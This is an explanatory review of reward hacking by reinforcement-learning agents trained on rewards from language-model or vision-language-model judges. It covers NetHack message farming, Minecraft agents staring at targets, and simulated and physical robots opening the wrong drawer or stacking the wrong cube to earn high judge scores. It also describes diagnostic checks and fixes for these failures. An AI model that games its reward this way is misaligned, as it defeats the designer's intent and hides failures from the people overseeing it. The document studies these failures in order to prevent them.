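*MaestroMotif* trains separate skills, such as descending or trading with shopkeepers, each with its own reward from a language model. It keeps the exponent of 3 but counts repeats only over the last 20 steps, which makes the method easier to use where counting over a whole episode is difficult. It also raises the cut-off, rewarding only the top 15% of scores, or the top 5% for the skill that explores a level.

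The shorter count brings back some of the incentive to farm. An agent that prints the same message on every step soon earns only r/8,000 each time, but one that waits about 20 steps between repeats earns the full r and could collect 100r in roughly 2,000 steps. *MaestroMotif* reports no agent that did this. The prompt for the exploring skill asks for players who find gold and scrolls but "do not drop them". An agent could otherwise drop a scroll and find it again, though the researchers don't say whether this is why they added the instruction.

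They also found that messages alone gave the judge too little context for these more specific skills. For example, a message that the player is hungry is good news if the player was fainting a moment ago, but bad news if the player was full. So they also gave the judge the player's dungeon level and experience level, along with changes over the previous 100 steps. Without the player's statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of its full level.

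The judge itself can also discourage repetition. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, replaced Motif's count with a new prompt. The judge compared two sequences of observations instead of two single observations, and the prompt steered it away from sequences with a lot of repetition. The resulting agents performed about as well on NetHack as agents trained with the count.

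This worked only if the reward model received some history and the judge gave its preferences during training. Without history, the reward model can't tell a repeat from a first appearance. When the judge gave its preferences in advance, performance collapsed, probably because the policy moved away from the behaviour that the judge had compared. The researchers refer to "degenerate solutions" but don't describe what the failed agents did, so we can't tell whether they were farming.

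*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) treats Motif as the state of the art on NetHack and adds its rewards to an agent that learns separate skills. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), the judge had to compare an agent's actions without information about the agent's current goal, even though turning left or picking up an object could be right or wrong depending on that goal. The reward model correctly predicted only 50.2% of the judge's held-out preferences, no better than chance. This agent lacked useful guidance, which is a different problem from learning to exploit guidance that is mostly good.

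### The agents that spared their pets

A hand-written reward can encourage worse behaviour than a reward based on a language model's preferences. Each NetHack player starts with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog, which can fight monsters and pick up objects. Agents trained only on the message reward killed their pets 33.4% of the time, compared with 99.4% for agents trained on the game's score, and also scored higher.

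The score gives an agent two reasons to kill its pet. The agent earns points for the kill, and it can then earn points for monsters that the pet would have killed. If the goal is to play NetHack well, the observed pet killing exploits the score, and it is far more consistent than any exploitation the researchers report for the message reward.

The 33.4% figure has a reported spread of about 25 percentage points, so some of these agents may have killed their pets often. The result also doesn't show that the agents learned to avoid hurting pets. Messages about kicking a kitten had some of the lowest scores, but the cut-off turned those scores into zeros, so the agents received no penalty for these messages. The agents may have spared their pets mainly because they had little to gain from killing them.

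Their better score is weak evidence of good play, since agents can score highly without leaving the early levels. The message reward also gives high scores to messages about killing newts and other weak monsters. The staircase tasks, where success means reaching the third or fourth level, are a better test. Agents trained on the message reward alone, with the repetition penalty in place, made significant progress on these tasks, even though the same reward model gave a high score to walking into a wall. Agents trained on the environment's reward never succeeded at them.

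## Agents rewarded when a caption or image seems to match the goal

NetHack prints text describing events, but most settings don't. A designer can instead reward the agent according to how similar the vector (list of numbers) for a caption or camera image is to the vector for a written goal. CLIP, which most of the systems below use, has one encoder for images and another for text, and is trained to bring each image's vector closer to its caption's vector.

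For vectors a and b, the similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. A threshold of 0.5 rewards any two vectors less than 60 degrees apart and gives nothing for a worse match. A failed attempt is a false positive if its caption or image happens to fall within that angle of the goal.

### Rewards for chopping the wrong plant

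Du and colleagues ran their survival-game experiments in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Their language model, Codex, suggested goals such as "chop tree", and the agent's reward depended on the suggestion that best matched a caption of its actions. In the main experiments, the captions were accurate because they came from the game's own record of those actions. These agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty and nine for agents given exact rewards for sensible goals.

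Even with accurate captions, about 32% of the goals that earned rewards went against common sense. Codex sometimes suggested goals like "attack plant", and an agent that tried this in front of a plant got the reward. The caption matched the goal, so the error was in Codex's suggestion.

Du and colleagues then replaced the accurate captions with ones from a captioning model they had trained on 847 human captions and 900 synthetic ones. The model wrote full sentences such as "You collected a sapling from the ground", so they lowered the threshold to 0.5 to allow for the more varied wording. To measure the errors, they recorded an expert policy playing the game. For each achievement it unlocked, they calculated how often the reward would register that achievement and each of the others.

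The reward missed 11% of real achievements on average. It also often registered achievements that the agent had not unlocked, especially when their names shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". Chopping a tree was very likely to earn the reward for "chop grass". Chopping grass never earned it, because the human captions described the result, a collected sapling, instead of the action.

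Agents trained with this captioner unlocked fewer achievements than before, but still did fairly well across three runs. This is probably in part because the captioner only described actions that had succeeded, so an agent had to achieve something real before it could earn a false reward. The system also removed goals the agent had already achieved in the episode. When Du and colleagues turned this filter off in a separate test, agents learned only to repeat a few easy goals, much like the NetHack agents without a repetition penalty. The drop in achievements shows that the caption errors hurt performance, but not whether agents learned to seek out the false rewards.

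### Similarity without order or meaning

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue that cosine similarity makes false positives likely. They give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", instructions that use nearly the same words but lead to very different results.

The problem is easy to see with a crude encoder that only counts words. The two instructions share three of their four words, so their similarity is 0.75. "Do not take the red pill" is even closer to "take the red pill", at 0.82. Word counts also ignore order, so "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance" has a similarity of 1 with the dangerous instruction "perform maintenance, then turn off the machinery". Trained encoders capture much more meaning, but Huang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in them.

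Researchers took recordings of an agent correctly following an instruction and altered the recording or the instruction so that the two no longer matched. They played the recording backwards or added "do not" to the instruction. They also joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the recordings or the instructions, or removed one recording or one instruction. The mismatched pairs still got high similarity scores, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the models with similar pairs as examples to reject.

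Next, they trained agents to follow a list of instructions in each of three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, the agent has to collect keys and escape from rooms. In Minigrid, it has to touch objects in a set order. In Crafter, the instructions led towards mining a diamond. One reward compared the current instruction with the latest image, and another, adapted from Du and colleagues' method, compared it with a short stretch of play.

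In all three games, both kinds of agent scored lower than agents with no similarity reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat easy actions that earned rewards, such as moving in one direction, instead of making the harder, well-timed moves that the instructions required.

Rewards for an instruction accumulated until they reached 2.0, and the system then moved on to the next one. An agent that received 0.5 per step from a false match could therefore have an instruction counted as complete in four steps.

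Good test results did not prevent these problems. In Crafter, about 98% of the matches the models accepted on the test recordings were correct. But those recordings came from expert play, and a learning agent fails in many ways that an expert never would. The fixed instructions also caused some of the damage in Crafter. They did not cover zombie attacks, for instance, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that following them held the agents back.

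### Are false rewards worse than missed ones?

Huang and colleagues think false positives do more harm than false negatives, which are successes that earn no reward. To test this, they replaced the vision-language model's rewards with exact ones based on the game's internal data, then added one type of error at a time. In the first experiment, they either removed x% of the correct rewards or added small false rewards over x% of the map. Adding false rewards lowered scores more than removing correct ones.

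This comparison isn't quite fair, because the same percentage can produce very different numbers of errors. On a map with 1,000 locations and 20 correct rewards, an x of 10 would remove two correct rewards or add 100 false ones.

In the second experiment, agents had to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with a novelty reward to help them explore. They reached the exit in every run with the novelty reward alone, and also when the researchers added exact rewards for following the instructions. When agents could also earn small rewards for getting close to each target, their success rate fell to 73.3%. When they could earn the rewards in any order, it fell to 16.7%.

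The agents in the last group kept pursuing the reward for the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key they needed to open it. They got stuck on the part they could reach, even though completing all the steps would still have earned the most reward. This is a clear case of exploitation and shows what can happen to an agent when its reward ignores the order of the instructions. But the reward was hand-written, so the result doesn't show how often a real vision-language model makes that mistake.

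Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which treats the added reward as an estimate h(s) of how much reward the agent can still collect from situation s. Part of the agent's shortfall comes from errors in this estimate, and in simplified form its upper limit is

c × (U + O).

U adds up how far h is too low along the path of the best policy, O adds up how far h is too high along the path of the policy in training, and c is a constant. If h is cautious enough, O is zero or negative. But an overestimate, unlike an underestimate, can attract the agent to the situations where h is too high, which increases O and can lead to more overestimates.

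The feedback is a good reason to worry about false positives, but we can't infer how much harm occurs from an upper limit on it. Missed rewards can also do a lot of harm. Without the novelty reward, agents in the same three rooms never reached the exit, but exact rewards for following the instructions raised their success to 100%. False positives did more harm than missed rewards in Huang and colleagues' experiments partly because the agents had another reason to explore.

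### Rewarding each match only once

To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BiMI, short for binary mutual information:

r = max(m − f, 0).

Here m is 1 if the similarity is above a strict threshold, set so that about 90% of known correct matches would pass, and 0 otherwise. The number f is the share of steps in the previous round of play that the model marked as a match for the same instruction. A match that occurs on 2% of steps earns 0.98, while one that occurs on 60% of steps earns 0.4. The agent gets the reward once and then moves on to the next instruction, so it can no longer accumulate reward from a long series of weak matches. However, a single false match can make it skip an instruction.

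Subtracting f comes from mutual information, a measure of how much information one thing gives about another. If the model's output is a match almost all the time, a match gives little information about what the agent has done.

The table gives scores for the version that judges the latest image. Higher scores mean that agents completed the subtasks more reliably.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
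|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Single reward above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the Minigrid score, and most of the gain came from rewarding each match only once. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI and the novelty reward worked much better together than either did alone, and agents received far fewer rewards for falling off cliffs. But in Minigrid, the novelty reward did almost as well by itself. In Crafter, every version with a similarity reward scored lower than having no added reward. Subtracting f made performance worse there, because agents must repeat actions like drinking water to survive, and BiMI reduces the reward for frequent matches whether or not they are correct.

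Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, say BiMI has not effectively solved the false-positive problem. They found that CLIP's similarity score rose and fell erratically while a simulated robot correctly moved to press a button. When they photographed five robot tasks from three camera angles, the image vectors clustered by angle instead of task. They also warn that irrelevant actions often earn small positive scores, which an agent can accumulate instead of doing the task.

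MARVL fine-tunes the image encoder and divides tasks into stages. It also measures background scores during the first 10,000 steps and suppresses rewards near that level. It outperformed earlier similarity rewards on eight simulated robot tasks. It requires an image of the goal for each stage, not just a sentence describing the task, though the paper shows that other models can generate these images.

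### Minecraft agents that stared at their targets

MineCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on YouTube videos of Minecraft, scores how well the last 16 frames of play match an instruction such as "hunt a cow". In *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Lu (2024) found that this score often fails to rise as an agent approaches the cow. In one example, it went up and down as the agent walked towards the animal. Agents trained with this score as their reward tended to stop at a distance and stare at the cow.

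The hunting task requires the agent to approach the animal, attack it, and chase it when it flees. Even with MineCLIP's help and a large reward from the environment for a kill, the agent succeeded in only 0% to 5.3% of attempts, depending on the animal. Agents with no help succeeded in 0% to 2.5%.

Jiang and Lu changed MineCLIP so that it marks which parts of the image contain the target. Their new reward is

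r = average of (m × k) over all parts of the image,

where m is 1 where the target appears and 0 elsewhere, and k is largest at the centre of the image. An agent can increase this reward by moving closer, which makes the animal look bigger, and by facing it directly. Success rose to 71.3% for cows, 68.8% for sheep, 58.3% for pigs and 29.5% for chickens.

When two target animals were nearby, removing the extra weight on the centre lowered success at hunting cows from 67.0% to 14.5%. Jiang and Lu think the agents were trying to keep both cows in view, which stopped them from approaching either one.

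Their measurements show a moderate correlation between MineCLIP's reward and the agent's distance from the animal, although they describe the two as uncorrelated. A perfect reward would have a rank correlation of −1 with distance, since it would always rise as the agent got closer. Across the four animals, MineCLIP's correlation was between −0.37 and −0.59, compared with −0.70 to −0.84 for the new reward. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) similarly reports that the correlation between the reward and how large a cow appeared was 0.62 and 0.66 for two versions of MineCLIP, and 0.81 for a model designed to capture the target's size.

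MineCLIP's reward therefore contains some information about distance, and the reward can be enough to learn easier tasks. Agents trained on it learned to chop down a tree in three out of four runs, as many as with the new reward. Trees stay in place, and the hard part of that task is attacking the same block for several steps in a row. Hunting is harder to learn from a noisy reward, especially when the agent already earns some reward by standing still.

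Suppose an agent stares at a cow for 200 steps with a steady similarity of 0.3. If it earns the similarity score on every step, it collects 60 without doing anything else. One possible repair is potential-based reward shaping, which rewards changes in the score instead:

r = γΦ(next) − Φ(now).

Φ is the score for a situation, and γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. If γ is 1, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so 200 steps of staring earn nothing extra. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this approach with scores learned from a vision-language model's preferences, partly because the approach makes errors in those scores less harmful.

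Rewarding changes in a score still depends on the score being reasonably steady. Jiang and Lu rewarded step-by-step changes in their own measure, and the agents performed poorly. The researchers suspect that small errors in locating the animal overwhelmed the real changes in its size.

### When similarity rewards worked

In Google DeepMind's *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, where true reward rose along with the judged reward, agents found, lifted and moved objects in a simulated house, and opened apps on an Android device. The researchers used CLIP's similarity scores in a different way, comparing the requested goal with a fixed set of alternatives:

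p = exp(s/τ) / (sum of exp(s′/τ) over all the goals in the set).

Here s is the image's similarity to the requested goal, s′ is its similarity to each goal in the set, including the requested one, and τ controls how much small differences matter. The agent received a reward of 1 if p was above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

This comparison helps because CLIP often gives similar scores to different goals. Suppose an image scores 0.30 for "red pill" and 0.28 for "blue pill". A reward equal to the raw similarity would hardly distinguish them. With only these two goals and a τ of 0.01, p is about 0.88 for the red pill and 0.12 for the blue one. But the comparison can only separate goals in the set, and it can't correct a model that scores the wrong goal higher.

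An episode also ended as soon as the agent earned the reward, so the agent could not keep collecting it by staring at an object. Most of the goals were easy to check from an image. A screenshot can show whether an app is open, but a single image can't show whether an agent picked up a key before it reached a door. These differences may explain why this study had much better results than Huang and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has tested them separately.

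As the model's size increased from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it made fewer errors on recorded attempts in the house, and agents trained on its rewards performed better on the true goals. The agents showed no sign of exploiting the errors that remained, but they might have found ways to do so with longer training, and the result comes from one kind of environment.

Wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP was trained on captions, which usually describe images rather than give commands.

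### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of similarity rewards have had mixed results. In *ARM-FM* (2025), an agent trained on CLIP's similarity scores made no progress on any of the Minigrid tasks tested. Huang and colleagues had suggested that Minigrid's simple coloured shapes are too different from the images in CLIP's training data. The goals in *ARM-FM* also included earlier events, such as picking up keys and opening doors, which a single picture might not show. The reward seems to have been too uninformative for the agent to learn anything from it, including how to exploit it.

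Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, had more success with simulated robots. Their reward also subtracts a penalty for looking like the starting situation. On images from successful attempts, the score rose from one stage of a task to the next 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used captions. Because the test included no failed attempts, it does not show how often a failure would score highly. Adding the reward to hand-written ones helped agents learn faster and succeed more often, but the hand-written rewards may also have limited how much the agents could gain by exploiting CLIP's errors.

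In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) gave simulated cars a small bonus when CLIP matched the view to descriptions of good driving. In the hardest setting, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. In the easiest setting, it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. The improvement in the hardest setting is uncertain, because repeating the training with the same settings changed the results by about seven or eight percentage points.

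Some of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly drove. In the hardest setting, 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no collision cost but very little reward for driving, compared with 5.2% without it. The bonus formula could encourage this. At full strength, the bonus is 0.1 × (s + 1)/2, where s is CLIP's similarity score, so raising s from 0.2 to 0.3 only increases the bonus from 0.060 to 0.065. A car can collect most of the bonus without driving well, and perhaps without moving much. Tetteh and Fleming do not show that this caused the inactivity. On a separate racing task, they found no evidence that CLIP's scores gave any warning in the 40 steps before a collision.

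## Robots that win a visual judge's approval with the wrong object

A designer can show a vision-language model a recording of an attempt and ask whether the robot has done the task, instead of rewarding similarity to a written goal. This checks success more directly, but the robot still exploited the reward in the nut-assembly task that Gumbsch and colleagues studied.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The judge, a general-purpose vision-language model called Qwen3-VL, answered 1 (done) or 0 (not done) after every step. These answers were the policy's only reward. The reward rose during training, but the nut did not end up on the peg in any of the five runs.

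The judge often declared success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. Gumbsch and colleagues measured this error on recordings of three successful demonstrations. They cut each recording off after every step, which gave them many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. The judge accepted 5.3% of the unfinished clips but only 0.6% of the finished ones.

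When the judge answers after every step, a policy can exploit even a 5.3% false-positive rate, because it has many chances to find a pose that the judge wrongly accepts. The robot can then hold that pose, much as the Minecraft agents stood and stared at a cow. In their other experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues asked for one verdict at the end of each attempt, which removes the incentive to hold a pose and needs far less computation.

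### Rewriting the judge's instruction

Their repair, Demo2Reward, changes only the instruction that the judge receives. A second vision-language model gets the current instruction, a demonstration with the correct answers, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. It then writes a new instruction. The system tests the new instruction on the clips and keeps it if it raises

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate.

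The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The search repeats this step 100 times.

The small weight of 0.01 makes the search very strict about false positives. Accepting one more of every hundred unfinished clips lowers the score as much as rejecting every finished clip. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and once the search finds such an instruction, it rarely moves on to a better one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran ten separate searches for each task and kept the best result.

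Under the new instruction for the nut task, the judge had to check that the grey nut was fully seated on the red peg with no visible gap. The table shows how the judge's errors changed on four tasks.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before | After | Finished clips accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
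| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

The judge still missed most of the successes in three of these tasks, but policies learned much better with the new instructions. In one set of simulated tasks, success rates rose by as much as 40%, and for pushing a mug under a coffee machine they nearly matched those of policies trained on the true reward. A physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test.

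This supports Huang and colleagues' view that false positives do more harm than missed rewards. But these policies also learned from demonstrations of the task, so they didn't depend on the judge's rewards to discover what to do. An agent learning from scratch might do worse with a judge that recognises only 15% of successes.

Some of the new instructions describe the recordings better than they describe the task. One calls a blue stick red. Two alternative instructions for closing a box require the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which the task did not. These oddities did no obvious harm, since policies trained with different instructions for the same task reached similar success rates. But they show how closely the search fits the instruction to a handful of recordings, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that it could fail if the visual conditions change.

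The recordings also never show a robot competently doing the wrong thing, such as putting the nut on a different peg. All the clips come from successful demonstrations, so every unfinished clip shows a robot partway through the right task. A false-positive rate of zero on these clips is therefore weak evidence of how the judge would score a competent attempt at the wrong task.

### Judges trained on robot videos

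RoboReward and Robometer are both versions of Qwen3-VL with further training on robot recordings, and their designers deliberately included failures.

For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had mostly recordings of successes, so they created examples of failure by keeping a video and changing its instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress towards "place pepper in the shelf" and as a complete failure to "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short. They trained the RoboReward model on about 45,000 examples to give scores from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

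Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained Robometer on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learned to estimate progress and success during an attempt, and to pick the better of two attempts. Some training examples paired a video with the instruction for a different task, and the correct progress score for these was zero. Others showed part of a successful video in reverse, as if the robot were undoing its work.

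Both judges have helped robots learn. Training with RoboReward-8B, the larger RoboReward model, raised a physical robot's success rate at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. With rewards from a person, the rate reached 90%. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of policies trained on its scores. They concluded that this accuracy helps predict how well a judge will work in training.

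Liang and colleagues saw RoboReward give high scores to attempts on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues later found the same fault in Robometer and showed that it can worsen during training even as true success improves.

### More right drawers and more wrong ones

In *CriticHack*'s main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer doesn't open far enough and the upper one opens more than 20 mm past its starting position.

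The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a judge's scores. In each training run, it made 5,040 attempts and received Robometer's estimated probability of success as its reward at the end of each one. Luo and colleagues then tested the trained policy on 512 fixed starting conditions. For the control, they trained the same starting policy in the same way but rewarded it for how far the middle drawer had opened.

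Over five runs with Robometer, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. In the control runs, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which could be noise. Three runs with RoboReward-8B gave results similar to Robometer's. The table gives the resulting rates and the results on a physical robot.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer | Physical robot: right drawer | Physical robot: wrong drawer |
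|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Among attempts that ended in either success or a wrong-object failure, the starting policy opened the right drawer about 55% of the time. This rose to 66% after training on true completion, but was 52% after training on Robometer. Training on Robometer's scores led the robot to open drawers more often, but did not make it better at choosing the right one.

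Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more runs for each reward. Across all eight runs, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 12 points. The two sets of policies had moved about equally far from the starting policy in KL divergence, so the difference isn't simply due to one set changing more.

A second starting policy, which had previously trained on both judges' scores, gave a smaller increase of 3.8 points. The researchers compared its attempts before and after training and found that most of the new wrong-object failures replaced attempts that had neither succeeded nor failed this way. Across five runs, 189 such attempts became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

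The training method that Liang and colleagues recommend for Robometer had the same problem. It penalizes the robot for each step and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In recorded attempts from a related experiment, the probability exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, and it did so earlier in the wrong-object failures. Training with this method raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 11.1 points and the success rate by 5.7.

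Luo and colleagues tested the simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm without further training. They ran 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 with each set of trained policies. Robometer's policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the control policies. The exact size of this difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points, but all three Robometer policies made the mistake more often than any control policy.

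### Why two common checks missed the problem

Before using a judge, a designer might check that it scores successes above failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures.

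The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The calculation is

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76, because the easy failures far outnumber these hard ones.

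The second check is whether true success rises during training, which it did in every Robometer run. A designer who saw success rise from 17% to 27% would have little reason to suspect a problem unless they also counted how often the robot opened the other drawer.

These results limit the conclusion that Lee and colleagues drew from their correlation. More accurate judges may well lead to more success, which is what the team measured. But a success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that fumbles from one that opens the wrong drawer, and the second could be worse in a kitchen or a laboratory.

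To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores fell to about 0.01, so Robometer uses the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer scored 0.60. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Like Robometer, it distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup but does not distinguish between drawers.

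The training data could explain this. A judge can often tell that a video and an instruction don't match from the kind of action or the surroundings, without identifying which of two similar objects the robot touched. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures in which the robot does the requested action to another object in the same scene. RoboReward's altered instructions partly serve this purpose, but they evidently didn't prevent the mistake with this cabinet.

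### Which outcomes become more common

Wrong-object failures increased even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes, at 0.61 against 0.64 on average. A simple model of training explains why.

Suppose training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

Σ p(c) r(c) − β Σ p(c) log(p(c) / p₀(c)).

Here p₀(c) is the share of attempts that originally had outcome c, p(c) is the new share, and r(c) is the judge's score for that outcome. The second sum is the KL divergence. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure.

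At the best set of shares, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't bring any further gain. The derivative with respect to p(c),

r(c) − β log(p(c) / p₀(c)) − β,

must therefore be the same for every outcome. Solving for p(c) gives

p(c) = p₀(c) × exp(r(c)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. Each outcome's new share is proportional to its old share times exp(score/β).

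With a weak push (a large β), an outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average for all attempts, much as in GRPO. When most attempts fail and score very low, wrong-object failures can score well above that average, as successes do.

A hypothetical policy succeeds in 17% of attempts, handles the wrong object in 14% and fails in some other way in 69%. If the judge scores these outcomes 0.7, 0.65 and 0.2, the average score is about 0.35.

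| β | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 23.0% | 46.1% |
| 0.1 | 65.5% | 32.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.02 | 93.7% | 6.3% | about 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both replace the other failures, which raises the average score. The wrong-object share peaks at about 34%, when β is around 0.14 and the average score has reached 0.65, the score of a wrong-object failure. After that, wrong-object failures score below average and their share falls. With enough pressure, successes replace them too, even though a success scores only slightly higher, at 0.7.

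Now swap the two scores, so that the wrong object gets 0.7 and success gets 0.65.

| β | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 28.1% | 25.6% | 46.3% |
| 0.1 | 41.6% | 56.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.02 | 9.1% | 90.9% | about 0% |

In the first rows of both tables, success rises by more than ten points, so a designer who stopped there could not tell from the success rate which judge was in use. With more optimization pressure, one policy becomes nearly perfect, while the other nearly always handles the wrong object.

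Luo and colleagues saw this second pattern in a more restricted experiment. Their policies turn random noise into robot movements. Here, they left the policy unchanged and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run with GRPO, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4.

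The formula worked well in this restricted experiment, where its assumptions nearly hold. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. The formula is only approximate when training can alter the whole policy. For the main drawer experiment, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the increases measured in the eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. One likely reason for the gap is that the formula only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

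Real attempts with the same outcome also receive different scores, so the exact calculation averages exp(score/β) over those attempts. Under strong optimization pressure, a few attempts with extremely high scores can then affect the result more than their group's average score does.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a version of the same formula that replaces the score with an action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's usual one. Their method trains a robot on attempts that a judge marks as successful, so any false positive becomes an example to copy. They found Qwen3-VL too inaccurate to be the judge without further training, so they first fine-tuned it on real attempts with correct success labels.

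### A prediction about coloured cubes

If the formula is right, a designer should be able to predict the problem from the starting policy's attempts alone. Luo and colleagues tested this with a second task, in which a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. Another cube lay nearby, which was either blue or nearly the same red.

The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, it usually reached for the same place and picked up the other cube. Stacking the wrong cube therefore mostly replaces stacking the right one, whereas on the drawer task a wrong-object failure could replace any kind of attempt. Robometer's scores also depended on position. With two reddish cubes, it scored stacks higher when the robot took the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was.

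The researchers made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong-cube stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, other cube nearly red | increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, other cube nearly red | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, other cube sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue | no increase | 18% | 0% |

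All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, policies trained on true success stopped stacking the wrong cube, so the increase came from Robometer's scores. In the second, the right cube happened to be in the position that Robometer scored higher, and success rose above 80%. This result could easily mislead a designer, because the same judge would fail badly if someone swapped the cubes.

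The third arrangement worked because Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. The policy chose one position for both colours, and on balance the first position scored better.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. The designer collects attempts from the starting policy, labels their outcomes and scores them with the judge. The check raises a warning if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. It was right in all nine studies of full training, and seven of those predictions were made before training began. It needs only 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run uses 5,040.

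Choosing which scores to compare is difficult. In the second arrangement, wrong-cube stacks scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.34 for all attempts. The comparison used for the drawers would therefore have predicted more of these stacks, but they disappeared. Comparing them with right-cube stacks, which scored 0.73, gave the correct prediction. To pick the right comparison, a designer has to understand how the policy makes its choices. The designer also has to think of the wrong-object failure before labeling it.

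### Putting the other objects back

When a robot moves the wrong object, Robometer still gives it a high score because something has visibly moved. Luo and colleagues remove that evidence. After each simulated attempt, they return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leave the robot and the named object where they are, and render the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new frames show the upper drawer back where it started and the middle one still closed.

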